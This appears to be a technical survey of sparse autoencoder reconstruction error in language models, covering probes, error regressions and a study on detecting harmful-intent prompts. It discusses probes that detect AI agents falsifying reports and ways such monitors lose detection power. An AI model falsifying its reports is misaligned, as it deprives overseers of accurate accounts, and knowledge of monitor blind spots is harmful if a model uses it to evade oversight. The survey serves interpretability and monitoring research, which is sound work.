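# Task-relevant information in the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

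## Activations, reconstructions and error terms, and how to test each for information

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, while a dictionary direction more often tracks something a person can name. The error term is the part of the internal state that the sum fails to reproduce, so anyone who studies a model only through the dictionary misses it.

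That would matter a good deal if the error term held information about whether a request is harmful or whether the model's own answer is a lie, but hardly at all if it were noise. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) lists preventing deception by AI agents among the hoped-for uses of SAEs, and a tool for that job should not lose the evidence of deception. Finding out what the error term holds takes care, because a classifier's success on it can have several explanations.

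### From the activation to the error term

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector of numbers, the activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave out the normalisation steps and write the residual stream after layer ℓ as

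h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, Attn is the output of a layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Later layers depend on this sum for the information computed by earlier layers. Lieberum and colleagues call it a bottleneck and conjecture that this is why small reconstruction errors in the residual stream hurt a model's predictions more than fairly large errors in the output of a single block.

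An SAE takes one such activation, x from here on, and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x). Each number is the strength of one latent on that input. The strength is never negative, and the function σ sets it to zero on most inputs. Each latent also has a fixed direction, which is one column of the matrix W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b_dec to produce the reconstruction x̂.

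L0 is the number of active latents, usually averaged over many tokens. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The SAE has far more latents than the activation has coordinates (fewer than 5,000), but almost all of the latents are inactive on any one token.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small:

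‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. *Gemma Scope* uses this loss, and each of its latents also has a learned threshold below which its strength is set to zero. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest latents, so they need no sparsity penalty. The earliest SAEs for language models instead penalised the sum of the strengths. None of these losses includes a term for concepts, labels or what the model does later.

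The error term is e = x − x̂, and therefore

x = x̂ + e

By definition, adding the error term to the reconstruction recovers the activation exactly, however good the SAE is. The error term has the same number of coordinates as the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) shows that a linear map from the activation can predict about half of the error term, so the error is not pure noise.

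The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Explained variance is one minus that fraction. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the common interpretation that an explained variance close to 1 means the sparse version retains nearly all the information in the original. This interpretation is reasonable for squared length but can be badly wrong for information, and showing why requires a way to test a vector for information.

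### Linear probes and their scores

The standard test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labeled vectors. To train one on activations, a researcher runs the model on texts with and without some concept, stores one activation per text (often the one at the last token), and fits a weight vector w and a constant b. The probe's score for a new activation x is w·x + b, and a high score means the probe predicts that the concept is present. If the probe does well on texts not used in training, a linear rule can recover the label from the activation.

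A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract this probe's accuracy from the real probe's. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

Most results on error terms are reported as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between yes and no, which makes probes easy to compare, but a monitor in use needs one. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents. With the cut-off set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the positive cases. At 2%, it caught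 56.8%. Two probes with similar AUROCs near 1 can therefore catch very different shares of positive cases at the same false-alarm rate.

Researchers also test probes out of distribution (OOD), on data from a different source or in a different style than the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with eight datasets. Some test prompts were in another language, and others had cartoon characters instead of historical figures. OOD tests often expose a probe that relies on a pattern that only happens to match the labels in its training texts, which an ordinary test would miss.

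### Four inputs for the same label

The same labels can go with four different vectors, and nearly everything known about the error term comes from comparing them.

An activation probe takes x as input and provides the baseline. A reconstruction probe takes x̂. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for instance, used logistic regression on reconstructions, averaged over all the tokens of a text, to classify sentences, news articles and reviews. An error probe takes only e. A latent probe takes the strengths f(x) of all the latents or a chosen few. A k-sparse probe is a latent probe limited to k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the k latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, using k = 16 for interpretability and k = 128 for accuracy.

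Two facts of algebra connect these probes. Suppose a researcher has trained an activation probe and now leaves its weights alone. Since x = x̂ + e,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

On every input, the probe's score is exactly the sum of a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error term. The gap in average score between the two classes splits the same way, which gives the share of the gap that the SAE dropped. Accuracy and AUROC do not split like this. The split also doesn't apply to a probe retrained on x̂, because the new probe has its own weights and may predict the label from a different direction.

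The second fact concerns latents. Putting the decoder's formula into a reconstruction probe gives

w·x̂ = (W_decᵀ w)·f(x) + w·b_dec

The right-hand side is a latent probe. Its weight for each latent is the dot product of w with that latent's direction, and the last term is a constant. So a dense latent probe, which can use every latent, can express any reconstruction probe. Most dense latent probes can't be written as reconstruction probes, because there are many more latents than coordinates and most settings of the latent weights don't correspond to any w. If a dense latent probe still tests worse than a reconstruction probe, the likely cause is overfitting, with too many weights for too few examples. A k-sparse probe can't express every reconstruction probe, so it may do poorly only because the concept is spread over more than k latents.

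A probe trained on error terms can miss a signal unless the researcher rescales the inputs first. Error terms usually have much smaller norms than activations, so the probe may need large weights to detect a signal in them, and most probe training penalises large weights.

### A reconstruction that keeps 98% and loses the label

If an activation is x = (3, 0.4) and the SAE's dictionary contains only the first axis, the reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 0) and the error term is e = (0, 0.4). The squared length of x is 9 + 0.16 = 9.16, and the reconstruction keeps 9 of it, or 98%. A probe with weights w = (0, 1) reads only the second coordinate. Its score on x is 0.4, with 0 from the reconstruction and 0.4 from the error term, which holds only the remaining 2% of the squared length.

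We can compute an AUROC for four equally common activations, (±3, ±0.4). The sign of the second coordinate is the label, such as honest or deceptive, and the sign of the first is an unrelated property, such as whether the text is in English or French. The dictionary now needs two latents, one for each direction along the first axis, because strengths cannot be negative. Explained variance is still 98%. An activation probe has an AUROC of 1, but a reconstruction probe does no better than chance.

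Something similar to the toy example happens in real models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few abnormally large values push most of the variance into a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. According to the paper, if the dominant direction has a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction elsewhere is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported one. This factor is roughly 890 for Qwen and 57 for the toy example. The effect is much weaker in some other dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the factor is about 2.1. These figures only measure variance, so probes are needed to test whether the unexplained part contains information about any label that people care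 about.

A lower overall error would not show that a reconstruction preserves the information a particular task needs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) constructs two reconstructions of the same data with equal squared error and sparsity, but each preserves a readout that the other distorts more.

### When the label is written twice

In a variant of the example, both coordinates carry the label, so every honest text gives (3, 0.4) and every deceptive text gives (−3, −0.4). The reconstruction and the error term are computed as before. An error probe still separates the classes perfectly, but so does a reconstruction probe, which needs only the first coordinate, so the reconstruction has lost no information about the label.

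An intermediate case is probably more typical. For example, the second coordinate might always match the label while the first matches it nine times in ten.

| Where the label is written | Explained variance | Activation probe | Reconstruction probe | Dense latent probe | Error probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second axis only | 98% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second axis, and the first in 9 cases of 10 | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
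| Both axes | 98% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The probe columns give AUROC. Every row has the same explained variance and the same error probe result, but the loss of detection ranges from total to none. The gap between the activation probe and the reconstruction probe measures this loss. The error probe does not, because the reconstruction may also contain the information found in the error term.

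Such redundancy is common. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to tell male-biased from female-biased words by their vectors, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process on what remained for 35 rounds. Accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied the same procedure to deceptive arguments written by language models and found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models.

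These counts probably overstate the number of separate copies of a label. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of the iterative method, which suggests that some later rounds were removing what earlier ones had missed. Still, two overlapping traces of a label are enough for it to appear in both the reconstruction and the error term.

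### Decodable, missing, used

An experiment on the error term can test whether the information is decodable from the error term, whether it is missing from the reconstruction, or whether the model uses it. An error probe tests only the first. Testing whether information is missing requires training an activation probe and a reconstruction probe on the same examples and comparing them on the same test set, preferably on OOD data as well. A dense latent probe is a useful check, since the latents may contain information that a linear probe cannot recover from the reconstruction.

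Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they decode. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small counterexample to the assumption that decodable information affects the output. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let a model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model picks answer 0 whatever Z is, even though Z can be decoded exactly from that score at the last step before the output.

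Evidence that a model uses information has to come from intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes the decodable information and tests whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn that if behaviour stays the same, the model may be relying on another copy of the information.

A monitor that only has to raise an alarm needs the information to be present in whatever it reads, whether or not the model uses it. Explaining why the model behaved as it did requires evidence that the model used the information.

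The answer to one question also doesn't determine the answers to the others. In the version with the label on both axes, suppose the next layer of the model reads only the second. A probe newly trained on the reconstruction finds the label on the first axis and scores perfectly, so no label information is missing. But if the reconstruction replaces the activation, the next layer receives 0 on every input, and because its weights are frozen, it can't use the first axis instead. Deshpande draws this distinction in general terms, noting that rotating all the activations would not harm any refitted linear readout, but would give the model's frozen weights an input they were never trained to handle.

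## What the error term consists of: predicting it from the activation

An SAE is a fixed function, so the activation x determines the error term e. Before 2024, nobody knew how simple the rule from x to e is. If a linear map predicts e well, the SAE must be missing or distorting the same directions across many texts. Engels and colleagues measured this on Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their 2025 revision added more layers and SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and it reports wider ranges than the first version.

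### Regressions on the error's size and direction

The researchers used about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and scored them on the rest by R², the share of the target's variance that a regression predicts. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

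One regression predicted the squared length of each token's error term from the full activation. Its R² was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95. R² was low in the first few layers, rose to between 0.8 and 0.95 for most of the model's depth, and dropped steeply in the last few layers. Error size was generally harder to predict for sparser and wider SAEs. Cruder predictors, such as the model's loss, the number of active latents or the length of the activation, did much worse than the full activation. Token identity did better than the full activation, but only in the first few layers.

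The other regression predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix B and a constant:

e ≈ Bx + c

Here the R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, which the paper's summary reports as "about half", and it fell as SAEs got wider and as L0 rose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the reported figure is an average over coordinates, not a share of the total variance. The two can differ a lot. If one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and is unpredictable, and another has a variance of 1 and is perfectly predictable, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression has predicted only 1% of the total variance.

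### Predictable errors with nothing missing

These R² scores alone don't show that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces, although Engels and colleagues inferred this from them. For example, if an SAE's only fault is that it shrinks every activation by 10%, then x̂ = 0.9x and e = 0.1x. A linear map predicts this error perfectly, with an R² of 1, yet no feature is missing, and every linear probe ranks the reconstructions exactly as it ranks the activations.

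The toy dictionary with only the first axis also gives an R² of 1, because its error term is the second coordinate of x, even though its reconstruction lost the label entirely. R² can therefore be 1 whether the reconstruction loses all of the information a probe needs or none of it.

Shrinkage is a possible explanation, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. The researchers tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x. Pure shrinkage would give 1, but they found about 0.5, which means only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along x. Uniform shrinkage therefore can't be the whole explanation.

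Uneven shrinkage could still pass the check. An SAE might reproduce one feature exactly and a second, orthogonal feature at half strength. For x = (1.7, 1), the error is then (0, 0.5), and its cosine similarity with x is again about 0.5. The error is perfectly linear in x, although the second feature is still in the reconstruction, only weaker. Probing the reconstruction can distinguish this case from a missing feature, but regressing the error on x can't.

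### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error term into two parts. The linear error is the prediction, Bx + c, and the nonlinear error is whatever remains of e after subtracting it. Engels and colleagues proposed a model of what each part contains. They write an activation as

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

where each y is the direction of a feature and each w is its strength, usually zero. Dense(x) stands for anything that a sparse sum of directions can't capture, such as noise or features with a nonlinear form. An SAE with m latents is assumed to learn the m most common features, though not exactly. The error term is then a sum of three things:

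e = (features the SAE has not learned) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

Introduced(x) is the SAE's own contribution, the difference between what the learned features really add to the activation and the SAE's version of them.

Under this hypothesis, the unlearned features are mostly in the linear error. If such a feature has a direction nearly orthogonal to the others, a linear map can extract it from x and include it in the prediction. The introduced error passes through the SAE's thresholds, so it should be mostly nonlinear. The dense component could be linear or nonlinear, but the authors guess that most of it is linear.

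They tested this interpretation on artificial data. The true features of a real activation are unknown, so they used SAE reconstructions, whose latents are known, as stand-in activations. They then masked some latents and added noise. The method's estimate of Dense(x) had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the stand-in activations, and its estimate of Introduced(x) had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the SAE's output. However, the method failed on sums of random vectors. Without noise, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have stayed level as more features went missing, but it followed a parabola. They point out that random vectors are known to be a poor imitation of language model activations. If that explains the failure, the interpretation still depends on how closely real features resemble the directions an SAE learns.

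### How the two parts behave

Three experiments compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error directly. The first tested how well a linear probe on x could predict the squared length of each part. Suppose a vector is a sum of orthogonal unit directions y₁, y₂, …, each either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the directions present, and a linear probe with weights s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … gives exactly this number. The match is only approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the linear error was notably easier to predict than that of the nonlinear error, as one would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer ordinary features.

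For the second experiment, the researchers chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in size. It has about 16,000 latents and was trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained one new SAE on the linear error, which left about 0.54 of the variance unexplained, and another on the nonlinear error, which left about 0.59. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per new SAE and then predict, from the explanation alone, where the latent would be active. Its scores were about five percentage points higher for latents from the linear-error SAE.

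Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained about 41% of its variance, and its latents were nearly as interpretable. The linear error is a linear function of the whole activation, so it can contain features that the original SAE had learned but reproduced too weakly. This gives the linear error an advantage in the comparison that is unrelated to missing features.

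The third experiment measured the effect on the language model's cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. Replacing x with x̂ raises this loss. Adding either part of the error back to x̂ reversed some of the increase, roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the linear error perhaps reversed slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that it holds information of its own, because adding back an error that the SAE introduced cancels a distortion.

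### Larger dictionaries fail on the same contexts

For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained as a function of the number of latents, W:

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The formula gives a total error of about 0.31 at 16,000 latents and 0.22 at a million, so a dictionary about 64 times as large removes less than a third of the error. The nonlinear error was about 0.122 of the activation's variance at every width, so by subtraction the linear error falls from about 0.19 to 0.10. This is the best evidence for placing unlearned features in the linear part, since wider SAEs learn more features and only the linear part shrinks. A higher L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. In the layers examined outside the middle, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, although there were few SAEs to compare.

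Larger SAEs also mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. The squared error of a smaller SAE on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted the squared error of a larger one with a high R², though the R² declined as the two sizes moved apart. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error barely changed. If a monitor needs information that the SAE drops in these high-error contexts, increasing the dictionary size will recover it slowly or perhaps not at all.

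The constant 0.186 in the formula suggests that adding latents can't reduce the error below some floor. Gao and colleagues had found a similar constant earlier in 2024 and suspected that it came from an unstructured component in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes their control experiment on random Gaussian data of the same dimension. The reconstruction error fell with width at an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, so extra latents hardly help with unstructured data. The survey also notes that a fitted constant extrapolates beyond the widths anyone has measured and doesn't prove that every method has an irreducible error.

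*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which many researchers had taken for training artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues deleted the subspace of these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, whereas an SAE trained after deleting the directions of an equal number of sparse latents still learned many. Some of the dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others help to regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are. Dense signals in the residual stream are therefore not just noise. However, the experiment concerns dense signals that SAEs do capture, so it doesn't show how much of the error term consists of similar ones. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse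 Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025, MIT thesis) hypothesizes that the subspaces SAEs systematically miss contain inherently dense features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions on which features an optimal dictionary can leave in its error.

An SAE's training data affects its error, as does its width. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on medical text. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, and both the size and the direction of their errors were less linearly predictable. After the linear prediction of the error was added to the reconstruction, more variance remained unexplained than for Gemma Scope, so the improvement came from reducing the linear error. This fits the idea that, at least within one domain, much of the linear error consists of features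 that a general-purpose SAE could have learned but didn't.

### Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If the encoder causes the nonlinear error by choosing poor strengths for the latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary directions frozen and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds a sparse combination step by step for each activation. The number of active latents stayed the same. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error stayed almost constant, so poor encoding is unlikely to cause most of it. Badly placed dictionary directions or the limit on active latents could still be responsible, since the experiment changed neither.

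The other approach used SAEs for the layer 19 residual stream and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP blocks, which add up to the layer 20 residual stream. SAE reconstructions of these components predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction x̂ predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but some correlation is guaranteed because the nonlinear error equals x − x̂ − (Bx + c), which includes x̂.

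### SAE errors against random errors of equal size

The regressions describe the error's structure. In an earlier experiment, Gurnee (March 2024, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*) compared the error's effect on the model with that of random noise. The experiment replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and, separately, with random points as far from the original as the reconstruction was. Gurnee measured the effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they diverge from the originals.

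Over 2 million tokens, residual stream reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as random errors of equal length. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage did not cause the gap, because giving the original activation the length of its reconstruction left the predictions almost unchanged. The gap also did not depend on errors accumulating over a passage. When Gurnee intervened on a single token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as a random error. The gap varied widely across tokens, with many reconstructions about as harmful as random errors and many others far worse.

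Gurnee listed several possible causes, including dense features, undertrained SAEs, and random noise being a bad baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If noise is spread evenly over all directions, much of it lies in directions where activations hardly vary and where the model may be insensitive. It would then do less harm than an error of the same length in directions the model relies on.

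Replies focused on the baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that this comparison was also flawed, because moving towards another activation subtracts the original one, and the subtraction by itself has a strong effect. They instead perturbed the activation along the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real ones.

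Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly spread noise, but the gap mostly closed with the new baseline. At layer 6, reconstructions and matched perturbations of equal length caused nearly the same divergence. Engels and colleagues later summarised this as the effect disappearing, but Lee and Heimersheim were more careful and left open why the match was much better in some layers than in others. Their evidence suggests that SAE errors are about as harmful as shifts of the same length along the directions in which GPT-2's activations ordinarily vary, which is where one would expect to find information that the model uses.

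## Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2: what the reconstruction loses

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs could compete with simpler methods on a task that people outside interpretability care about. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means recognizing prompts that ask a chat model for something harmful. They mainly compared linear probes on activations with probes on a few SAE latents. They also trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions, which tests more directly whether the SAE drops information that the task needs.

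### Making the prompts hard to classify

The activations came from Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model, at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. A prompt's label depends on what the user is asking for, not on the model's reply. A jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training) is still labeled "harmful" if it succeeds.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The out-of-distribution data combined harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset.

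Smith and colleagues then made both classes harder to classify. They put harmful requests inside jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios. They also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, for instance by asking how many words the text contains. A word-counting prompt still contains all the dangerous words in the original text, so a probe that responds only to such words will misclassify it. The OOD prompts used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not occur in training, such as repeating the text in capitals. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 OOD prompts.

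SAE latents helped the team clean the data. One of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The cleaning probably helped the activation probes too, since they could have learned the same accidental cues.

### Sparse probes and distribution shift

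Smith and colleagues expected activation probes to do well on the training distribution, but thought that probes on a few latents might generalise better. With enough data, a probe can avoid memorising its training examples, so its out-of-distribution performance depends on whether it learns patterns that really indicate harmful intent or accidental ones that hold only in the training distribution. The team assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger or violence, and that each concept would have its own latent or small group of latents. A probe restricted to those latents could learn few accidental patterns.

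The results were the opposite. The activation probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on 2 to 50 latents did better. According to the post's introduction, about 20 latents were needed to fit the training data, but in its detailed results the gap largely closed from 5 latents upwards. These k-sparse probes were nearly perfect in distribution but distinctly worse on the OOD set. Choosing the latents by their difference in average strength between the classes gave about the same results as choosing them with a sparse regression.

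One possible reason was that the SAEs did not suit chat data. The team had trained the chat model's original SAEs on its activations over ordinary pretraining text, formatted as user prompts with no model replies. Such SAEs might lack latents for features that matter mostly in conversations. The team therefore retrained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. In some versions they also reset a share of the latents to free them for new features, or added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

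Training on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the activation probe. In some cases, the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the activation probe on the OOD set. Neither the training method nor including the probe prompts made a clear difference, though the team suggested that their setup might be too noisy to show one.

### The reconstruction table

A reconstruction probe can use more latents than a k-sparse probe, which is limited to a few. The table shows how much worse a linear probe performed when Smith and colleagues trained it on reconstructions instead of activations.

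| SAE | Training set | Test set, in distribution | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original table doesn't label its metric, but it is probably AUROC, the only metric the post mentions for its probes. The table shows a difference of 0.00087 between two probes. Accuracy measured once on 4,046 prompts couldn't differ by that amount, because a difference of 3 prompts would be 0.00074 and a difference of 4 would be 0.00099. An accuracy averaged over several runs could, however.

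On the OOD set, the reconstruction probe has an AUROC of about 0.95, meaning that it ranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round. The activation probe misranks about one in a thousand pairs. With the fine-tuned SAE, the reconstruction probe misranks about one in twenty-five.

The post calls reconstruction probes "significantly worse" out of distribution in its introduction but "slightly worse" in its discussion. The table has no error bars, so "significantly" probably means "considerably" rather than "statistically significantly". Which description fits depends on how the probe is used. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested several published safety classifiers at a 1% false-alarm rate. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.939 caught 30% of harmful prompts, one with 0.959 caught 58%,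 and one with 0.998 caught 99.6%. These numbers don't carry over exactly, because the classifiers and prompts were different, but a drop in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.95 could well mean that a monitor goes from catching nearly every harmful prompt to missing about half of them.

Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the OOD loss from reconstruction by less than a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, although it closed about half of the gap for sparse probes. Perhaps it mostly helped the SAEs concentrate harmful intent in fewer latents, and did less to preserve information that the reconstruction had been losing. With so much noise, though, the difference between 0.048 and 0.039 may not mean anything.

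### A loss that appears mainly under distribution shift

The original SAE seems to lose almost nothing on the in-distribution test set, but its loss on the out-of-distribution set is more than 25 times as large. A researcher who tested only on in-distribution prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction was good enough for this task.

The earlier example with two coordinates can produce the same pattern. Suppose the second coordinate always matches the label, while the first matches it in 99.8% of training prompts but only 95% of OOD prompts. The SAE keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. A reconstruction probe then has an AUROC of 0.998 in distribution and 0.95 out of distribution. An activation probe that fits all of the training data has to rely mainly on the second coordinate, and it scores 1.0 on both sets. Losing the more reliable coordinate lowers the in-distribution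 AUROC by only 0.002, because the first coordinate predicts the label almost as well there.

A similar table could arise even if the reconstruction lost no information. If the SAE only weakens the reliable signal, the usual penalty on large weights may push the probe towards a stronger cue that is less reliable on new prompts. The SAE might also distort unfamiliar prompts and so shift their scores. To check whether the information is missing, one could train a probe on rescaled reconstructions of some OOD prompts and test it on others. If it scored close to 1.0, the reconstruction would still contain the information, and the original probe would have failed to find a rule that also works on OOD prompts.

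The table therefore indicates that Gemma's activations contain a signal that a linear probe can learn from the training prompts and apply to new ones, and that a probe trained the same way on the SAE's reconstructions generalizes less well. This does not establish that the SAE deletes harmful intent. The table also doesn't show that the missing signal affects Gemma's replies, because the team did not intervene on it.

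### Possible explanations, and an objection to the task

Smith and colleagues list several reasons why the sparse probes may have failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. It may also depend on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that linear probes generalise so well. The SAE may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or its dictionary may lack some of the directions. Latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favour the real ones. The team guesses that several of these are true at once.

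Only some of these can explain the loss in the table. A reconstruction probe can combine any number of directions, so its performance doesn't depend on whether harmful intent decomposes into a few latents. Missing or badly learned directions are the more natural explanation, and they are faults of the SAE. The team makes the same distinction, saying that better training might fix these faults, whereas a concept that doesn't decompose into a few latents could be a fundamental problem for the method.

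A commenter on the post thought the comparison was unfair. Given clean labels for a concept, a linear probe finds the direction that best predicts them, so it is in some sense the optimal tool for this job. An SAE gets no labels and loses some of the activation. It may also have learned the model's own version of the concept, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. The commenter suggested that predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

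This is a good reason not to expect latent probes to beat activation probes on the training distribution. It is less convincing out of distribution, where the best direction for the training labels may be the wrong one. It also doesn't explain the reconstruction table, where both probes use the same method and labels and only the input differs. Even if the SAE has learned the model's own version of harmful intent, the benchmark's version was harder for a probe to find in the reconstruction than in the original activations.

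Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to what the team inferred from the sparse probes. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes. To Marks, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He does count poor reconstruction as a limitation of SAEs themselves. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that a method should work on tasks people care about. Nanda said slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. He added that this experiment was only one of several reasons the team decided to put less work into SAEs.

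In a related defence, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery. But researchers can't discover something in the reconstruction if the SAE has left it out.

### Do the probes detect intent or keywords?

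In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt the activation probe's near-perfect score. They trained probes on several of the same datasets, using activations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% in distribution, but probes trained on other collections of harmful prompts recognised only 0% to 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% accuracy in distribution.

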